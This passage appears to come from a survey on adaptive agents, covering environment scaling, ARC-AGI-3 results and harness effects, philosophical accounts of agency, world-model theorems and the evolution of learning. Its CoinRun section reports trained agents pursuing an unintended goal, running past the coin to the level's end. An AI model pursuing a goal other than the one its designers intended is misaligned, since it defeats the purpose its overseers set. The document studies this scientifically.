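LaMer practised on many Minesweeper boards, but the rules of Minesweeper never changed. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that this sort of practice mainly builds skill under one set of rules, and that agents often fail when the rules change. They complain that researchers use the term "environment scaling" for three different things, and propose separate names:

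- Trajectory scaling adds more or better attempts at much the same tasks under the same rules.
- Task scaling adds new goals, constraints or starting positions under the same rules.
- Environment scaling adds new rules, which may change the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes or the feedback it gets.

In Minesweeper, these might mean replaying the same boards, adding boards with more mines, and making each number count the mines two squares away. (A "task" here is narrower than in most meta-RL papers, where a task includes its own rules.)

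Under this classification, generating goals for a web-browsing agent counts as task scaling, no matter how many websites are covered, if the agent interacts with them all in the same ways. AutoEnv counts as environment scaling because it generates environments with different rules and scoring methods. So does EnvScaler, which builds new sets of software tools for agents to use.

Zhang and colleagues also require a new environment to be different from the agent's point of view. They define the distance between environments *E* and *E′* as

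*d*(*E*, *E′*) = largest value, over all permitted policies, of *D*(records from *E*, records from *E′*)

A record lists the agent's observations, its actions and the feedback over a fixed number of steps, and *D* measures how much the two probability distributions of records differ. If *d* is zero, the agent cannot tell the environments apart by any permitted way of acting, even if their code has nothing in common. This is one reason why a large number of environments may not help. If a generator rewrites the same online shop in a thousand programming styles, the results count as one environment by this measure.

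However, this definition also counts changes that don't affect how an agent should act. If a designer repaints the walls of a maze, the records change completely and *d* is large, but the same policy works as well as before. Only hidden variation, like the friction in the puck example, makes adaptation worthwhile. A more useful measure might be how much reward an agent would lose by acting in *E′* as if it were in *E*.

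The rules of an unfamiliar environment can come from ordinary code or from a learned world model. Code is easier to control and check, while world models can cover a much broader range of situations. DeepMind tried the second approach by placing SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model, in 3D worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates from a prompt. If an agent does badly in such a world, it may be hard to tell whether the agent misunderstood the rules or the world model broke them.

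The position paper by Zhang and colleagues argues for environment scaling but doesn't test it. The benefit of adding rule sets might well level off, as it did for OmniRL beyond 10,000 training worlds. Those worlds all came from one generator, and worlds from a second kind of generator might have helped more than extra worlds from the first.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), released in March 2026, is a demanding test of whether language models can adapt to new rules. It consists of 135 small video games designed by the foundation's own studio. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It learns from the standard prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. It must work out what the keys do, what the shapes are and what counts as winning, without any words, numbers or familiar symbols in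 the games to help.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what players learned in earlier ones. An agent therefore has to adapt as it moves through a game, whereas agents in XLand adapted over repeated trials of one task. The designers checked that players couldn't get past the later levels by luck. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

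To make sure the games differed from each other, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too alike. This test is closer to what matters for an agent than Zhang and colleagues' distance is, because changing a game's appearance would barely affect the length of the program that solves it.

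The score rewards learning from few actions. If the agent completes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for levels that the agent completes faster than the baseline. Squaring makes waste expensive, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the game's score is the weighted average, with zero for any level the agent doesn't complete. A further cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

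Suppose an agent completes the first three levels of such a game. It matches the baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and four times as many on the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 0.11

An agent that finishes 60% of the levels can score only 11% on this benchmark, so an agent with a low score may still have made quite a lot of progress.

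The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. It excludes people who gave up, so 100% is a higher standard than average human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. But only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time before each one.

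Official runs also stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible, since an agent that slow would score at most 4% on the level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so the rule prevents an agent that starts slowly from reaching later levels where it might have done better. Like the short tests that Wang, Shao and colleagues warned about, the rule may undervalue agents that learn slowly but keep learning.

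### Memory and the rise in scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on the older ARC-AGI-2, where a model works out a rule from finished examples, so it was good at inferring rules from evidence that someone else had chosen.

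OpenAI examined some of the failed games and attributed much of the failure to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees. After each move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

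OpenAI then ran the public games with two changes. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history grew too long, a summary replaced it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The official harness effectively controlled part of the model's memory, and a model can't build on a hypothesis the harness has deleted. The Adaptive Agent likewise failed to adapt when DeepMind gave it a plain recurrent memory. In both cases, a poor score could come from poor memory even if the agent could work out the rules.

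ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. That is reasonable, but a standard harness can disadvantage models that depend more on the information it discards. ARC Prize now tests models both with its standard harness, which lets a model select notes to carry forward, and with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories.

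*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the first such pair of scores, from September. The later standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
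| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, though many reports compared them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Of the two November models, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

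GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort help to explain the gap. On the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every level from medium up, and TNW gives 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. The model seems to use part of the extra reasoning to work out again what the standard harness has deleted, which is less necessary when it can remember its conclusions.

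With the adapter, the best models learn these games about as efficiently as the people in the baseline, or more so. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Its weights didn't change during play, so it adapted in context, and to a much wider range of rules than XLand's.

### When the harness supplies the method

A harness can also structure how the model investigates. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a system called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In each game, the model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

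With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two changes. When a game scored below 80, Schema reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. These reruns explain part of the increase, but are unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

The foundation warns against relying on the public games, which are easier than the private ones and which designers can study in advance. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness from Duke and 97.1% with it, but scored 0% on another game in both conditions. When someone adapts a method to a few games, it may succeed because that person understands those games.

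The 2026 ARC Prize competition is a better check on this, because entries run offline on games that the entrants haven't seen. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used an open language model and reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test hypotheses with short batches of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files that remain available when the context fills up. Frieder didn't train the model's weights on the test games or train a separate policy for exploring.

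RL² agents had to learn through reward that testing things was worthwhile. In Frieder's system, a person designed the procedure and a pretrained model could follow it. GPT-6 Astra seems to need less such help. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them.

Written memory also makes hypothesis testing easier to study. With the Adaptive Agent, it was hard to tell whether the result of one test had affected which one it tried next. With an agent like Frieder's, an experimenter could delete a rejected hypothesis from the file and see whether the agent tests it again. If it did, that would show the agent had been using the file to guide its exploration.

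### How much credit the training environments deserve

The companies whose models score highest don't disclose which environments they trained them on. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may differ in size and in their training text, algorithms and tasks. Any of these differences, or better note-taking, could have contributed to the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. Comparisons between harnesses are much easier to interpret, because the model stays the same and only its memory and instructions change.

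Another risk is that models have trained on games very like the ones in the test. The foundation considers it overfitting to train an agent on large numbers of generated games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. DeepMind trained the Adaptive Agent for XLand in essentially the same way. Millions of generated tasks could cover the possibilities so thoroughly that a model hardly needs to adapt to a new one.

The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC data. It is weaker evidence that the model was trained on huge numbers of generated puzzles, since it could have learned the colours from public examples.

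The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones. A model that had practised on thousands of other grid games would still have to find out what each new one required. Practice would give it a better prior, including an idea of what keys usually do and what a goal might look like, so it could learn the rest from fewer actions. It could rely mainly on recognition only if it had trained on near copies. There is a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's servers.

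The scores are strong evidence that language-model agents can adapt to unfamiliar rules, but weak evidence that they learned this from diverse environments. Using an open model wouldn't settle this, because published weights don't show what a model was trained on. Researchers could instead train separate copies of one pretrained model on 10, 100 and 1,000 rule sets, with the same total practice and the same harness. They would also need a copy with no environment training. If that copy adapted to the private games as well as the others did, pretraining and the harness would explain the adaptation.

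## How far adaptive agents meet accounts of agency

Whether a system's behaviour amounts to agency is a separate question from where it learned to adapt. People who study the question disagree, mostly because they mean different things by "agency". Their accounts are easiest to compare when we apply each one to the same three imaginary devices. Each device controls a room's temperature by pressing one of two buttons. In most buildings, the red button heats the room and the blue one cools it.

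- A thermostat presses red below 20 degrees and blue above.
- A robust controller is a neural network with no memory. It trained on thousands of simulated buildings with the usual wiring, and it keeps a draughty hall or a small flat near 20 degrees at the first attempt. It never gets better with experience.
- An experimenting controller has a memory, and it trained on buildings where either button might be the one that heats. In a new building it presses a button, checks the thermometer, and uses what it found in later trials. Its weights stay fixed throughout.

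The experimenting controller does in miniature what the Adaptive Agent did in Wrong Pair Disappears.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with goals and other mental states when doing so helps us predict its behaviour (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024). He called this the intentional stance. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with his physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from a system's physical make-up, and his design stance, in which we predict it from the system's design.

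On Dennett's account, the three devices differ by degree. The intentional stance works for the thermostat but adds nothing, since anyone who knows the one-line rule can predict every press. The robust controller also follows a rule, but that rule is spread over a great many weights, and the goal of 20 degrees is a much better guide to what the controller will do in a new building. The stance is most useful for the experimenting controller. If an electrician swaps the buttons, someone who assumes that the controller pursues 20 degrees and that it can find out which button heats will predict that it makes one mistake and then switches buttons.

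MacDermott and colleagues turn the idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value.
2. For every achievable level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that reaches it. Taking the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence.
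3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better it predicts than guessing.

If *q* is the probability that the best of these behaviours gives to the action the system takes, and *k* is the number of actions available, then

goal-directedness = E[sum over decisions of (log *q* − log(1/*k*))]

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and it can see which side the cheese is on. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the average of log *q* is −0.50. Guessing gives log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Random behaviour scores 0, and so does any system that can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from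 the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

In a building with the usual wiring, the thermostat and the robust controller both score 0.69 per press towards a goal of 20 degrees. If we instead test them over five trials of one press each, in buildings where half have swapped buttons, both score 0, because they are right every time in half the buildings and wrong every time in the others. The experimenting controller has to guess in the first trial but is right in the other four, so it scores 4 × 0.69, or about 2.8. The thermostat therefore looks perfectly goal-directed or not goal-directed at all, depending on the range of circumstances we test.

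Scores also grow with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. This makes sense if the scores measure evidence, but it means a thermostat's total isn't comparable with an XLand agent's.

### Sensitivity to consequences

Prediction from past behaviour can mislead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate a causal test, in which a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently.

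In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It slides the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter alters the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose it.

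Further interventions show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter makes the cheese appear wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice of direction has no effect on anything, it should stop adjusting. A system that kept changing its behaviour even then would be doing so for some reason other than the consequences.

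Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat fails because it would behave as before. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy is in general not an agent, because it is frozen.

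The robust controller fits this description, but the experimenting controller is harder to place. Its weights are frozen, and so is its full rule for choosing the next press from its history of presses and temperatures. But its rule for a single trial does change, from pressing red in a cold room to pressing blue. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining the mouse in the same grid repeatedly, free to change its decision rule based on earlier attempts, and observing it once its behaviour has settled. If we treat those attempts as trials, the experimenting controller passes the test. This seems the better reading, since the test is meant to establish whether consequences affect behaviour, and it shouldn't matter whether they do so through weights or memory.

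Even so, the controller passes only for changes its training prepared it for. If neither button worked and a lever controlled the heating instead, it might keep pressing the buttons indefinitely.

### Norms of the system's own

A stricter account comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*. They set three conditions and illustrate them with borderline cases.

Individuality means that a system maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A living cell does this by producing its own membrane. A robot usually counts as one thing only because someone assembled it or because an observer finds it convenient to treat it as a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues object that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

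Interactional asymmetry means that the system actively adjusts how it interacts with its environment, though it needn't supply the energy. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it but controls its flight with small wing movements. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in almost the same way as someone who falls, but only the diver brought the fall about.

Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. Parkinson's tremors start in a person's own body but don't succeed or fail by any such standard. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the cat is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because its movements help keep it alive.

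Formally, an agent is a network of interdependent processes that would run down in isolation, and it adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

All three controllers fail because nothing in them depends on whether the room reaches 20 degrees. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that a system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency, and this describes most reinforcement learning fairly well. On their account skill makes no difference, so a bacterium is an agent but the best player of XLand is not.

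Accounts that base agency on self-sustaining processes don't require an agent to be alive, since those processes could be habits or patterns of neural activity. Norms can also come from outside the agent, as social norms do, but the individual has to internalise them, and success or failure must have some effect on the individual. So the fact that designers chose the reward doesn't by itself rule out agency. The larger obstacle is that a trained network carries on unchanged whether it succeeds or fails. During training, failure does change the weights, but a separate algorithm makes the changes, and the network does nothing to keep itself going.

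*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) follows this approach, tracing agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy. It explains well why 20 degrees isn't the thermostat's own goal. It is much less useful for predicting what a controller will do if the buttons are swapped, because two controllers can both fail the definition and behave completely differently.

### How the answer depends on the observer

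Abel and colleagues argue that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer has to make. They start from a four-part version of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its outputs to its inputs. For each requirement, they look for a choice that could change whether a system meets it.

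The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can often be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The same problem arises for agents built on language models. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, so it matters whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with the software that holds its memory.

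The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own test. If the observer leaves out the variable that is the system's actual goal, the test will label that variable's immediate causes as the goal.

An observer can too easily find goals in a system's behavior. Abel and colleagues note that someone could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal, or a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. To rule out such cases, the observer needs a further principle about which goals are meaningful.

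Whether an agent is adaptive depends on which changes count as adaptation. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, because different inputs produce different actions, but not if only a change in the rule counts. It is uncertain whether the experimenting controller passes the causal test because the answer depends on this choice.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may be too strong. Someone who wants to know whether a controller will cope with rewired buildings has good reason to look at changes between trials and ignore those within a single press. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames could be chosen by how well they predict or explain, which returns to Dennett's view. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the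 whole approach, because their definition requires an agent to mark its own boundary and have its own norms. The four-part version drops both requirements, which is partly why it leaves so much for an observer to decide.

| Account | Thermostat | Robust controller | Experimenting controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Works, but adds nothing to the one-line rule | Useful in buildings with the usual wiring | Useful even if the buttons are swapped |
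| Measured goal-directedness, usual wiring, per press | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 once it knows the wiring |
| Measured goal-directedness, unknown wiring, five trials | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Causal test, device alone | Fails | Fails | Passes, if the policy is its rule for a single trial |
| Causal test, including design or training | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Norms of its own | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Relative to a frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

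The robust controller is much more capable than the thermostat, but only the intentional stance distinguishes them here. The experimenting controller stands apart on the causal test and in the measured scores because of how it behaves when something it can't see has changed.

### Whether a capable agent must contain a model

We might also want an agent to have a model of what its actions lead to. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and even a policy can be seen as containing a model implicitly (Zhu 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model narrowly as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that any agent able to pursue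 a wide enough range of goals has such a model encoded in its policy.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent observes the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal is either a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

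Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate every *p* to within

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.05 when *n* is 201. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best chance of success at *n* = 501 still reveals *p* to within 0.1. An agent that usually fails at long goals therefore still needs an accurate model to do even this well.

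The proof relies on a kind of bet. Suppose a lever works with some unknown probability. The agent chooses between two goals for 20 pulls, at most *r* successes or more than *r*, and its first action shows which it has chosen. "More than *r*" is usually easier when *r* is 0, and "at most *r*" is certain when *r* is 20. As *r* increases, a perfect agent switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" at the median number of successes. If the lever works 35% of the time, the agent switches at *r* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which adds to the error.

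Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns only the next state, a single policy can be optimal whatever the value of *p*, so *p* cannot be inferred from that policy.

They also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

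*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state, provided *δ* is below one half. For deterministic agents in fully visible environments, Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences, and that the error then shrinks faster as *n* grows.

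The result for hidden states is limited because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. In the proof, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until the right states come up. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

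None of this shows that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem establishes only that the policy contains the information. A network could make all the right choices without working through possible futures.

The theorem also does not transfer easily to agents like the experimenting controller. It requires varied goals in one environment with fixed probabilities, whereas adaptive agents face rules that differ from task to task. One could treat the hidden rules as part of the state of a single large environment, but the theorem would then require that actions can lead from one set of rules to another within an episode, and none can. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which Richens and colleagues discuss, is closer to this case. According to it, agents that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in their environment must have learned a causal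 model.

### Whose goals the agent pursues

An agent can end up pursuing a different goal from the one its designers chose to reward. The clearest demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a generated level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

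*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels with a coin always at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. Agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They still dodged the obstacles, so they had kept the ability to play but used it to reach the wrong place.

In training, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand wall earned the same reward. Generating more levels of the same kind doesn't help, because the coin is always by the wall, however much the terrain varies. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and saw the same behaviour. In tests, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. A test that recorded only how often the agent got the coin would have made it look fairly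 successful.

The coin may have attracted the agents slightly. In the 2021 experiments, even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

Varying where the coin appeared in training changed what the agents pursued. In the 2021 study, the more often the coin was placed at random during training, the less likely agents were to ignore it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead varied how far from the wall the coin could be. Spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was apparently enough to train an agent that could cope with coins anywhere in the level, presumably because an agent that ran straight for the wall would sometimes miss the coin and lose the reward.

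Under accounts of agency based on behaviour, the agent that runs to the wall is goal-directed towards the wall. Its measured goal-directedness in the test levels would be higher for that goal than for the coin. The designers didn't intend this goal, but it isn't a norm of the agent's own in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense either, because it is a by-product of where the designers put the coin, and reaching the wall does nothing to sustain the agent.

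An agent with memory that receives its reward as an input may be able to correct this kind of mistake. If training had included levels where the wall gave no reward, such an agent could try the wall, get nothing, and go for the coin in the next trial. Agents in XLand-MiniGrid had to infer their goals this way. Even when this works, the agent is finding out what someone else chose to reward.

### A profile of adaptive agents

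The criteria for agency differ between accounts, so assessing adaptive agents on each of several dimensions is more informative than giving a single verdict.

Agents trained on many generated tasks are quite flexible, but within limits that reflect their training. The Adaptive Agent, for example, failed at Spacer Tool. The strongest language-model agents are more flexible, because they can learn the much wider range of rules in ARC-AGI-3.

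The agents do explore, but not consistently. RL² agents only sometimes learn to give up reward for information, and the Adaptive Agent may only have tried the possibilities in order. Hypothesis testing is easier to recognise in Frieder's ARC agents, but a person designed their procedure.

The best evidence that agents form an internal model comes from looking inside particular agents. For example, the memory of the controller for OpenAI's robot hand held a rough estimate of the cube's size. Using a model to plan is a further step. The Schema harness does this explicitly on ARC-AGI-3, but the planning is part of a procedure that people supplied.

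These agents persist in a goal for as long as the episode lasts. The Adaptive Agent kept its goal through failed trials, but its input always included that goal. When researchers replaced the 2021 XLand agent's goal partway through an attempt, it readily switched to the new one.

Of the criteria for agency, these agents do worst on setting their own goals. They choose intermediate steps, such as which two objects to bring together, but the end they work towards comes from a reward function, an instruction or an accident of training. To meet Barandiaran and colleagues' standard, an agent would need to have something of its own to lose by failing, and to act to protect it.

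## Whether environmental diversity is what produces agency

The idea that minds exist because their surroundings are complex is older than the AI experiments. Its best-known version is the environmental complexity thesis, which the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (1996) presents in *Naturalism and teleology*. The thesis is that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. An animal whose food and predators never varied could manage with fixed behaviour, but most animals face conditions that require different actions at different times.

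The thesis is about what cognition does for agents, so it presupposes that agents exist. It can explain why a bacterium might benefit from better senses without explaining how anything capable of benefiting arose. In *The animal sensorimotor organization*, Keijzer and Arnellos (2017) raise the related concern that the thesis may be less suited to explaining how the bodily organisation of animals originated.

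The biological evidence is mixed. Lyon reports in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its environment is, though the number is a less reliable guide to the complexity of its behaviour. But among lacertid lizards, species from fluctuating climates tend to do worse on tests of behavioural flexibility than species from stable ones. Energy needs may be part of the reason. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) point out in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* that a larger brain may help an animal survive changing conditions but also needs more energy.

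An animal can also cope with variety by ignoring it. A poisonous animal has protection whether or not a predator is near, at the price of making poison it often doesn't need. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, work out when it pays to use information instead. In their model, one jellyfish always swims away briskly, and another swims away only when it senses a predator. The second can spread through the population if

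*γ* × (chance of staying put when there is no predator) − (chance of staying put when there is one) > cost of the sensor

Here *γ* is their measure of complexity. It compares what the jellyfish loses by fleeing needlessly with what it loses by missing predators, given how common predators are. A value near 1 means both mistakes matter about equally, and a value near 0 means that only missed predators matter.

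Suppose the sensor is poor but uses almost no resources. A jellyfish that treats both kinds of error alike might stay put 69% of the time when it is safe and 31% of the time when it isn't. Cognition can then spread only if *γ* is above 0.45. With the same sensor and a strong bias towards fleeing, the jellyfish might stay put 31% of the time when it is safe and 7% when it isn't, and the threshold falls to 0.22. So cognition can spread in a fairly regular environment if the animal has the right bias. Complexity here depends on whether different situations call for different actions and how much is at stake in each, not on how many environments there are.

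### When learning is worth having

The timing of environmental change also matters for learning. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise a 1991 model by the biologist David Stephens, in which learning has an advantage when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one. For example, if red berries are safe in every generation, a bird that eats berries needs only an inborn preference for red. If the safe colour changes every day, yesterday's experience is useless. Learning helps if the safe colour differs between generations but stays the same throughout a bird's life.

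Meta-RL has the pattern that favours learning in Stephens's model. Tasks differ between episodes, so fixed responses fail, but each task keeps its rules for a whole episode, so what the agent learns in the first trial is still true in the fifth. RL² and XLand have this pattern by design. But a training program usually draws each task independently of the last, whereas an animal is usually born into a world much like its parents'.

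*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change help determine when learning evolves. It also explains that this is hard to test because comparing living species requires assumptions about their evolutionary past, and "change" means different things in different models.

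Selection experiments avoid the first problem because the experimenter controls the history. Dunlap and Stephens (2009) remarked in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that there were few hard facts about how learning evolves. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, describes fruit flies that lived under different patterns of change for 30 generations. Whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on how reliably a fly's past experience indicated what to do next, combined with how fixed the best action was. In a second experiment, lasting 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells became better at learning about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours showed the reverse.

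This is good causal evidence because the experimenter changed the environment and learning evolved in response. But the experiments explain learning, a skill that some agents have. The flies were agents before the experiment began, and those that evolved not to learn were still agents at the end.

### Networks that learn not to learn

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler applied the biological question to RL², asking when training on many tasks should produce an agent that learns and when it should produce one with hard-coded behavior.

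Their main example is a machine with two arms, which the agent can pull *T* times. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm pays *μ* on average, and *μ* stays the same within a task but differs between tasks, centred on −1 with a standard deviation of *σ*ₚ. This is the diversity of the tasks. Individual payouts also vary around *μ*, with a standard deviation of *σ*ₗ, so a larger *σ*ₗ makes the task harder to learn. If the agent tests the risky arm *n* times and then sticks with whichever arm seems better, its expected total is

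−*n* + (*T* − *n*) × E[*μ* if the agent's estimate of *μ* is above 0, otherwise 0]

The first term is the average cost of testing, and the second is what the agent gains afterwards by using the risky arm when it looks good. The formula gives these results:

| Diversity (*σ*ₚ) | Noise (*σ*ₗ) | Pulls per task (*T*) | Best number of tests | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
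| 2 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 26.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 17 | 42.3 |

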